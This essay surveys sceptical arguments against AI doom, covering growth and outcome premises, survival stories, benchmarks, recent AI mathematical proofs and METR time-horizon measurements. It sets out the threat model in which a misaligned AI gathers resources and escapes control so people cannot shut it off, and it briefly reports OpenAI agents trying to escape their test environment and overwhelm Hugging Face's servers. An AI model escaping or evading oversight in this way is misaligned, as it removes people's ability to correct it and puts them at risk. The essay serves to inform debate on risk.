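# Arguments against AI doom: slower progress than expected, or great progress without catastrophe

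## The argument for AI doom and the two places where sceptics reject it

AI doom is the prospect that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity or permanently take away its power to decide its own future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". According to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, backed him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent.

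Many well-informed people reject this argument. Growth sceptics doubt that AI, or its effects on the world, will grow as fast or as far as the argument requires. Outcome sceptics accept large growth, at least for argument's sake, but deny that catastrophe follows.

Both camps use a few terms loosely. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, though some writers require only that it automate most human tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, though a stricter definition sets the threshold at the combined intelligence of humanity. *Alignment* means that an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. A misaligned system has goals that differ from theirs.

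*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability of doom. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, takes a list of estimates from Wikipedia: above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pioneered the study of the danger; 50% for Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the training method behind ChatGPT; 10 to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and 0% for Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner. A P(doom) means almost nothing without a definition and a deadline, and these figures do not measure the same thing. Amodei's includes deliberate misuse by people. The list gives 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, but New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* gives 10%, a figure that covers thirty years and assumes weak regulation. The same article reports a 2023 survey of AI experts with a median of 5%, which covers the next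 hundred years and assumes that superintelligence arrives.

### Two premises and four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the case for doom to two premises. The first, called the growth premise here, is that AI systems will become extremely powerful. The second, the outcome premise, is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Together, the premises imply that AI systems will destroy humanity, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one of them.

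Cappelen and his co-authors count extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as the destruction of humanity. In near-extinction, the human population falls drastically over thousands of years. In loss of autonomy, AI dominates so completely that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. Loss of political control alone doesn't count, so humanity survives on this definition if AI systems govern but people still run their private lives much as they like. Others would call that permanent disempowerment and count it as doom. Cappelen and his co-authors also consider a period of a few thousand years, while most public estimates cover decades or a century.

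"Extremely powerful" means only powerful enough to threaten human survival, which need not require superintelligence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine millions of AIs of roughly human ability in charge of weapons systems and large parts of the economy, and they think strategic competition between those AIs and people could end in destruction. So a proof that superintelligence is impossible would not be enough to refute the growth premise.

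In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for the bleakest version of the outcome premise. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, so they neither choose its goals directly nor can easily read them. (Believers in doom describe AIs as "grown, not crafted", a phrase that the blog Internet of Bugs attacks in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*.) Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't depend on whether such a machine really wants anything. On whether the chess program Stockfish wants to win, they write "That's between you and your dictionary", a line that irritates the critic in The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*.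 Their point is that Stockfish will checkmate you either way. They argue that a superintelligent system would gather energy and computers, because these help with nearly any goal, and would plan well enough to get round anyone who objected. Amadori and colleagues give the example of an AI that covers the surface of the planet with data centres. People would die because they were in the way or needed the same resources, even if the AI bore them no malice. Nobody would get a second attempt, since once the machine had escaped control people could no longer switch it off or change its goals.

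Against this, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne set four "survival stories", their name for the specific ways in which humanity might come through:

- *Technical plateau.* The science proves too hard, and nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, whether by its own doing or in the hands of terrorists. The growth premise fails.
- *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. The growth premise fails again, this time by choice.
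- *Alignment.* Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. The outcome premise fails.
- *Oversight.* Some extremely powerful systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. The outcome premise fails.

They picture the stories as slices of Swiss cheese, a standard image in accident prevention. Each slice is a layer of protection with holes in it, and a disaster happens only if it passes through a hole in every one. A single working layer is enough to prevent disaster, so an estimate of P(doom) on this scheme depends on how reliable each layer is once the others have failed. Four layers give much less protection than they seem to if they fail together, because the same commercial race that defeats a ban also produces careless alignment work.

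### Speed, scale and direction

The growth premise combines several forecasts. Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, separates three of them in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) and calls the package the "superintelligence perspective".

The first forecast is imminent *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, creating a loop that speeds up progress dramatically. The second is imminent superintelligence, in which the loop quickly produces systems far more capable than the most able humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is imminent transformation, in which superintelligence remakes the world very soon after it arrives, perhaps with a century of technological progress in ten years, whereas electricity took decades to change how people live.

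Without the word "imminent", each forecast would still be a claim about where AI is heading, so doubting the speed of progress differs from believing that it has a ceiling. Williams cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest software tasks that the best AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. That length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. Ten doublings make a thousandfold gain. They would take a little over three years at four months each, nearly six years at seven months each, and twenty years if progress slowed to one doubling every two years. Someone who doubts only the speed of progress is disputing how long these doublings will take, whereas someone who believes in a ceiling thinks the tenth will never happen.

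Over a few thousand years, the growth premise depends only on how capable AI can eventually become. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make this reply to people who expect language models to run out of human-written text or never learn to plan. They say such obstacles may matter more over the next few decades than over the next few millennia. Slower progress would still affect the chance of doom, because researchers might use the extra decades to solve alignment, build better oversight or persuade governments to agree a ban. A successful argument for slow growth therefore mostly makes the other survival stories more likely, by an amount that depends on whether anyone uses the time.

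The forecast of rapid transformation needs separate treatment because it concerns the world outside the laboratory. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, thinks the people who predicted fast improvement in AI have clearly been right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that real-world obstacles slow the *diffusion* of any technology, meaning its spread into use by firms, governments and households. Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, points out that their argument is not necessarily at odds with fears of existential risk. He seems right, because a system can be dangerous without being widely adopted. *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, by Shalizi and a co-author, mentions the OpenAI agents that tried to escape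 their test environment and overwhelm the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. This did not depend on publishers or hospitals adopting the technology.

Williams calls his position "responsible scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI capabilities are improving fast, does not dismiss today's systems as "stochastic parrots" (programs that string words together without understanding), and does not assume that human abilities rest on a mechanism that machines could never copy. Williams's reasons for this position include two results in mathematics. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and an AI did so in July 2025. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics,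 which he had found by working with the company's model Claude. Williams reports that others have since verified the proof.

Williams is still a sceptic, partly because he thinks that crazy things rarely happen and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead put the burden on the sceptic to explain how humanity survives. Williams's prior carries real weight against a forecast for the next few years, but much less against a claim about the next few thousand.

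Williams thinks none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive. At most, he thinks, they show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and transformation more gradual than believers expect. He considers it hugely important that the overall direction of change stays the same, because society would still go through the same upheaval, only later and in patches.

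Some sceptics do dispute the direction. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport holds that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Williams lists among the responsible sceptics, denies that intelligence is a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to humans to machines. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that the same process will produce its successors. If Pinker is right, the disagreement is about more than speed and scale. Williams's claim therefore holds for the arguments he rates as strongest, but not for all of them.

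### Who denies what

The table sorts the main sceptical positions by the claim each one rejects. It relies on statements collected in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) for Pinker's view on goals and for the views of the computer scientist Michael Littman, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, the philosopher Magnus Vinding and the technologist Jeff Hawkins. These statements date from 2015 to 2019, before ChatGPT, and the speakers may have changed their views since.

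| Premise | Claim the sceptic denies | What the sceptic holds instead | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Machine intelligence can rise far beyond the human level | Intelligence is not one quantity that keeps going up | Pinker |
| Growth | Present methods lead to AGI or superintelligence | Bigger language models will not get there | Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist; Newport |
| Growth | AI will soon speed up its own development | Self-improvement will be slower, or is not where the field is heading | Williams; Littman |
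| Growth | Very capable AI will change the world quickly | Institutions absorb new technology slowly | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Growth | Development will continue until AI is extremely powerful | AI systems will not want to improve themselves, and will bring about a halt | Peter Salib, legal scholar |
| Outcome | A very intelligent machine would seek power | Being smart is not the same as wanting something | Pinker |
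| Outcome | Developers will fail to correct dangerous goals in time | Smaller failures will come first, and people will learn from them | Shah |
| Outcome | A hostile AI would defeat humanity | One machine cannot outmatch a civilisation of people and machines; people can shut networks down | Vinding; Hawkins |

One person can appear in several rows, as Pinker does. He can consistently doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea and argue that, even if it were, a superintelligence would have no reason to conquer anyone. Williams also addresses both premises. In conversation with Mounk, he says he expects a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time, but finds the arguments that a rogue superintelligence will kill everyone "not very persuasive".

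A few critics do not fit in any row of the table because they object to the terms of the debate. The linguist Emily Bender criticises how the news decides who counts as an expert on AI, and Prospect cites her complaint to support the view that the real counter-argument is about the framing, not the probabilities. Her criticism of journalists may be fair, but it does not contradict either premise.

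### Two other classifications

Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, sort experts' views into three doctrines. The *dominance doctrine* is that whoever builds superintelligence first gains enough military and economic superiority to neutralise every rival easily. The *extinction doctrine* is the doom argument. The *replacement doctrine* is that AI takes over much human work but leaves states, capital and the economy recognisable.

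Believers in dominance accept the growth premise and trust the operators to keep control, which makes them outcome sceptics. Their view is not reassuring, because whoever controlled such a system could stage a coup, as Amadori and colleagues note. Replacement is harder to place because it includes both LeCun, who expects slower progress, and essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman of OpenAI, who predict dramatic progress within a few years. The scheme is useful for guessing how a government that holds one of these views will behave, but less useful for identifying which premise someone denies.

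Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". Their headings include "Crux of Time Illusion", for the view that the danger is too distant to bother with, and "Negative Anthropocentricism", for the view that some abilities belong to humans alone. They separate denialists, who dismiss the danger altogether, from sceptics, who grant some risk but doubt its extent. The survey gathers a great many objections, but it labels them as errors before examining the arguments, so the classification cannot help readers judge whether a given sceptic is wrong. It also includes people who need not deny doom at all. Those listed under "Something Else Takes Priority" would rather spend money and attention on biased algorithms, unemployment or climate change, and they could hold that view while believing both premises.

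## Whether machine intelligence can keep rising, and whether current methods can take it there

The growth premise fails for good only if something stops AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. Some sceptics think the idea of ever-rising intelligence is confused. Others accept the idea but doubt that language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can achieve it. Events since 2022 have counted against several of the sceptics' predictions, but most of those events were in mathematics, where a machine can work without waiting for results from the outside world.

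### Is intelligence one quantity?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later designed the ARC-AGI tests discussed below, set out the objection in principle in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that any problem-solving ability is specific to some class of problems, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. In his view, human intelligence is specialised for human life and depends on a body, an upbringing and a civilisation's stock of books and tools, so he thought a better brain alone would gain much less than people imagine.

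The no free lunch theorem is a weaker argument against superhuman AI than it seems, because it averages performance over all conceivable problems, and nearly all of those are patternless noise that nobody will ever need to solve. A machine could do no better than people averaged over all those problems and still beat them at chemistry or war. Chollet's argument that individual intelligence depends on civilisation's accumulated knowledge is stronger, though language models have already been trained on a large share of civilisation's books.

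Pinker has made a similar objection for years, and in autumn 2026 it became part of a public dispute. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him on X to a debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth, and gave his arguments in an open letter. Alexander wrote a long reply, and Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) followed in November.

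In the passage that Alexander quotes from the open letter, Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity. He also argues that a system's knowledge of the world limits what it can do, and that it can get this knowledge only by observation and experiment. From this he concludes that believers in doom have imagined an omniscient machine and mistaken it for a forecast.

Alexander offers statistics against the first premise. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, which Pinker himself has written about. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds, and a general factor that ranks whole species. For AI, Alexander cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. Someone who knows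 a model's overall strength can therefore mostly predict its score on a new test.

Alexander also cites *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues. It argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size is not one quantity either. A snake, for example, may be dozens of feet long but only a few inches tall. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person. Alexander's point is that a word can be perfectly clear in extreme cases even if it is vague in borderline ones.

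The 80% figure doesn't show that the underlying abilities are connected. Developers give each generation of models more data, more computing power and more kinds of training, which would raise the scores together even if the abilities were quite separate. This hardly matters for a forecast, since the extrapolation works as long as the abilities keep rising together, whatever the reason. Pinker's argument requires some important ability to lag while the others improve. Alexander answers that a system that keeps improving will eventually pass humans even at the things it is worst at. That assumes its weak areas will keep improving too, which a sceptic about present methods would deny.

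Pinker's second premise is harder to dismiss. Thinking harder does not reveal the result of an experiment nobody has run, and an AI that designs drugs still has to wait for the cells to grow. But the doom argument does not depend on AI being omniscient. People are also limited by what they have observed, yet some have conquered others who knew less or planned worse. The premise gives good reason to expect new knowledge of the physical world to arrive slowly, but little reason to expect machine intelligence to stop rising near the human level.

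### Speed and numbers as substitutes

Even if Pinker is right that "more intelligent than any human" has no clear meaning, a mind could still be called superhuman for its speed, which can be measured without a scale of intelligence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who take a version of Pinker's worry from the philosopher David Chalmers, point to this reply in Bostrom's work. A being that had exactly the thoughts a human would have, but a trillion times faster, would get through a year's thinking in about 30 millionths of a second.

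The limits on experiment still apply to this being. During the week a cell culture took to grow, the being would do the equivalent of 19 billion years of human thinking without any new observations. Speed therefore helps most in work that doesn't require waiting for physical events, such as mathematics and much of programming.

A large number of less capable AIs can also substitute for superintelligence. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. Cappelen and his co-authors distinguish extreme power from superintelligence with the example of millions of AIs of roughly human ability, none of which would need to exceed human level.

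On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, coordinated by a few mathematicians who did not shape the content as experts. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent, in less than four days.

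Copies of one model share its blind spots, so 10,000 of them are worth less than 10,000 different mathematicians. Even so, a ceiling near the human level would not by itself make anyone safe. A sceptic who relies on a ceiling has to argue for one so low that even a vast number of fast, tireless copies would be harmless, and neither Chollet nor Pinker does.

### What LeCun and Marcus say is missing

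LeCun thinks machines can reach human-level intelligence, but he doubts that language models will. In September 2026 he called them "not a viable path" to it, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. LeCun thinks an intelligent system needs a *world model*, an internal picture of its surroundings that lets it predict the effects of its actions, and that it must learn this largely from video and other sensory data. He predicts that larger language models will stall short of human ability, but that a different design may reach it.

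He has also offered a mathematical argument in talks since 2023. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of sending the answer off course, and the model can never recover. An answer of *n* tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. At one error per thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. The algebra is correct, but a system can recover from errors by rereading its work, running its own code or throwing away a bad draft.

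Marcus has complained for decades that neural networks are unreliable. He argues that they do well on cases that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on others. By 2022 he had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI models, failed at very simple sums, such as counting the trophies on a table after you put down two and then add one. His remedy is to combine neural networks with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules of logic.

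Marcus is now less sceptical of the growth premise than his reputation suggests. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says the claim that machines are superintelligent is "not true yet, though presumably true eventually". He thereby gives up the argument for a permanent ceiling. He still has doubts about the method and the timetable, but he spends most of his effort on the outcome premise.

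Current models also lack the ability to keep learning during use. A developer normally fixes a model's billions of numbers before releasing it. The model can use whatever is in the current conversation, and software can keep notes for it, but the work does not change the model itself. It is like an employee who forgets every lesson overnight and starts each morning with a notebook. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave this limitation as one of his reasons for putting AGI about a decade away. But someone might find a way to overcome it as soon as next year.

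All three complaints are weak as arguments against doom because they apply to bare text predictors, which are not what companies sell. Companies train their models further by trial and error, and they attach search tools, memory and programs that check the results. LeCun could be right about pure language models and the growth premise could still be true, because the systems built around those models could go on to do everything he said language models could not.

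### The benchmark record

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. When the set appeared in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated. The test had changed slightly between the two scores, because Epoch had corrected many errors and cut the set from 50 problems to 43, but changes of that size could not account for the rise.

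The ARC-AGI tests address the sceptics' complaints better, because Chollet designed them to measure how well a system handles something new. In ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, the test-taker has to infer a rule for coloured grids from a few examples. In ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, it plays small games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and remember what it has learned. Humans can solve all the games. The best model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

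In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each score came from a different *harness*, the software that passes each new observation to the model, keeps the record of play and carries out the model's moves. The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which is neutral between companies. The higher one came from a harness that let the model use OpenAI's own features for managing its context, the material it can take into account at once. A long game produces a long record, and a player that loses track of what it has tried will waste moves, which probably accounts for many of the points missing from the lower score.

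The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing different companies' models, and the foundation uses it that way. The 99.9% score is more informative for judging what the technology can do when its makers support it properly. The 37-point gap does show that the model depends on its notebook, which could support the view that the lack of learning during use is a deep flaw. But a better notebook closed the gap, and nobody had to invent a new kind of AI. The games are short compared with a job held for years, so the result shows only that memory over the length of a game is not the barrier it seemed to be in March. How far any test score carries over to paid work, which involves long tasks and matters of judgement, is a separate question.

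### The proofs of autumn 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, unlike a benchmark problem, had no known answer when Claude attempted it. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they can be. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve it, though the attempt had led to a new result on a related question. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he and Claude had a proof.

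Levent Alpöge posted his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, rather than as a conventional written proof. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which uses it to formalise mathematics, certified the result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement expressing "full confidence" in the proof.

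A check of this kind can go wrong in two ways. First, the checking program could contain a bug, which is why the groups ran several checkers. Programmers have written versions of Lean's core in different languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Second, the code could prove something slightly different from the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out before the certification that Lean cannot rule this out. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the standard Lean library. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge says his method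 also proves a more general version.

Claude had help from Alpöge, who chose the approach. He started from a result that Sergei Stepanov proved in 1969, a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, notes that no human yet fully understands the proof.

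LeCun's formula doesn't fit this episode well. If a model had written 17 million lines in a single pass, with an average of only one fatal error per million lines, the whole would have been correct about once in 24 million attempts. A checker that rejects bad steps lets the system try again, so errors don't build up. The episode partly supports Marcus, who has long wanted people to combine neural networks with literal, rule-bound programs like Lean. But that combination already exists, and it succeeded on a problem that people had failed to solve for more than 160 years.

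The Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence. 24 Kanal's *Неизвестная модель OpenAI решила математическую задачу, над которой работали почти 100 лет* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produced a 165-page proof, and that GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting it into Lean and checking it. The proof concerns a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reports that humans have not yet verified it as confidently as the Riemann proof. There is also a dispute over how independently the agents worked. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on the problem with Alpöge and using an OpenAI tool, suggested that news of their progress might have reached OpenAI, though he said he was accusing nobody. OpenAI denied any unauthorised use of their material.

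### Failed forecasts and untested claims

Some of the sceptics' predictions have failed. In June 2022 Pinker, Marcus and several others argued by email with Alexander and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about what larger language models would be able to do. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalls that the sceptics were more struck by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more struck by its abilities. Alexander predicted that later models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 could solve the trophy-addition problem.

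In 2023 Pinker noted that the models of the day could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". Later models overcame this failure. His doubt about exponential improvement is harder to judge because it depends on the measure. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially, but scores on a test capped at 100% cannot keep growing that way. Alexander chose these examples to embarrass Pinker, so they don't fairly represent everything Pinker has said about AI, but they show the risk of treating a current failure as a sign of a permanent limit.

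The forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better at predicting the Mathematical Olympiad. They gave AI a 2.3% chance, or about 1 in 43, of winning a gold medal by 2025. One miss that large could be bad luck, but that seems less likely given the jump on FrontierMath and the Riemann proof. All three are in mathematics, though, so they are weaker evidence than three misses in unrelated fields would be.

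The believers' record is also mixed. Williams thinks a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, about AI up to 2026, has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo went on to lead *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Pinker observed in late November that 2027, the year its authors had thought most likely when they published, was about six weeks away, though he granted that their median dates were somewhat later. Nobody can score that forecast yet. Correctly predicting that AI would get better at chat and mathematics is some evidence of good judgement about AI, but it is weak evidence for a forecast of what a superintelligence would do.

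Several of the sceptics' other claims have hardly been tested. Neither of the autumn proofs required an experiment, so they don't test Pinker's second premise. A field such as drug discovery would test it fairly, by showing whether better reasoning reduces the number of experiments scientists need. LeCun's claim about world models is also untested, because a system can excel at number theory without being able to cope in an unfamiliar kitchen. None of the results above involves a model that gets steadily better at one job over a year of doing it.

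The record doesn't rule out a plateau either. Alexander expects AI progress to level off eventually, but he argues that nobody has given a compelling reason to put the limit at any particular level, and the sceptics who named one in 2022 put it too low. Shortages of computing power, data or money could still limit progress.

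## Whether test scores show what AI can do in real work

METR's chart of task lengths, which is based on tests, is the main evidence that AI will soon complete projects that take people months. In 2026 OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on how often AI agents succeed at jobs the companies' own staff give them. The agents succeeded far less often than forecasts based on the chart would suggest. Some growth sceptics conclude that AI is less capable, and improving more slowly, than the forecasts assume.

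### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on them. The average time of the people who succeed counts as the length of the task. Then, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve to each AI agent's results. The curve gives the agent's chance of success at a task of any length, and one can write it like this:

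P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, or the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the success rate on the same curve is 80%.

Both horizons are measured by how long the tasks take a person. An agent with a 16-hour horizon may need only one hour for a task that takes a person 16 hours, and it will fail about half the tasks of that length in METR's set.

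The two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points give a *k* of about 0.6. On the same curve, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That figure is only an illustration, because METR's data cannot fix the curve that far out. But an employer clearly could not rely on this model to finish an afternoon's work unsupervised.

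METR measures tasks by how long they take people because that time predicts well whether AI agents will succeed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) adds that agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step.

Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in the projected horizon. Suppose the best agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, which is METR's long-run average, it reaches about 52 hours after one year and 170 hours after two. If it doubles every 3.6 months, which is close to the recent pace, it reaches about 160 hours, or four working weeks, after one year and 1,600 hours after two.

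### How far to trust the chart

METR can measure a model's limit only if it has tasks that the model fails. In January 2026 it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Within weeks the set was nearly too easy again. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

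This kind of noise does little to support the sceptics' case, because the true figure could just as easily be higher. In January Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours.

The human timings are another source of error. METR treats them as exact, though some rest on a few attempts and others are guesses because nobody finished the task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

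If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the line on the chart moves up or down without changing slope. Only an error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler raises but could not test. The times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the others, and AI would be improving faster than the chart shows.

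A larger METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added tasks that were more open-ended and far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. So the trend on METR's kind of task is probably real, even if its latest points are imprecise.

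### Naam's case against the charts

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI has improved exponentially on tests, but denies that the tests show what AI can do in real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), he compared the forecasters' figures with what OpenAI and Google had disclosed about their own staff's use of AI.

Forecasters often estimate a new model's horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with each five-point increase in the score. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours by themselves. The original *AI 2027* forecast predicted that AI would be completing tasks of several months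 by now.

The companies' figures are much lower. According to Naam, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates from the index were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times too high. *AI 2027* is off by a factor of more than 100.

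Part of this gap depends on whose working time is measured. METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the relevant field can be up to ten times faster. If the companies' task lengths describe their own experts, an hour of work at OpenAI may correspond to as many as ten hours on METR's scale. Naam acknowledges this but correctly points out that his gaps are much bigger than tenfold. Still, the full correction would leave factors of only about three and four. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every four months, AI would close the remaining gaps in about eight months.

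Even without any correction, a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 20 months. Naam himself notes that a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings. A low starting level would therefore delay the forecasts by only a year or two.

His claim about growth is more important. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew "dramatically more slowly" from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If so, the gap will keep widening.

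### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) how often its coding agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

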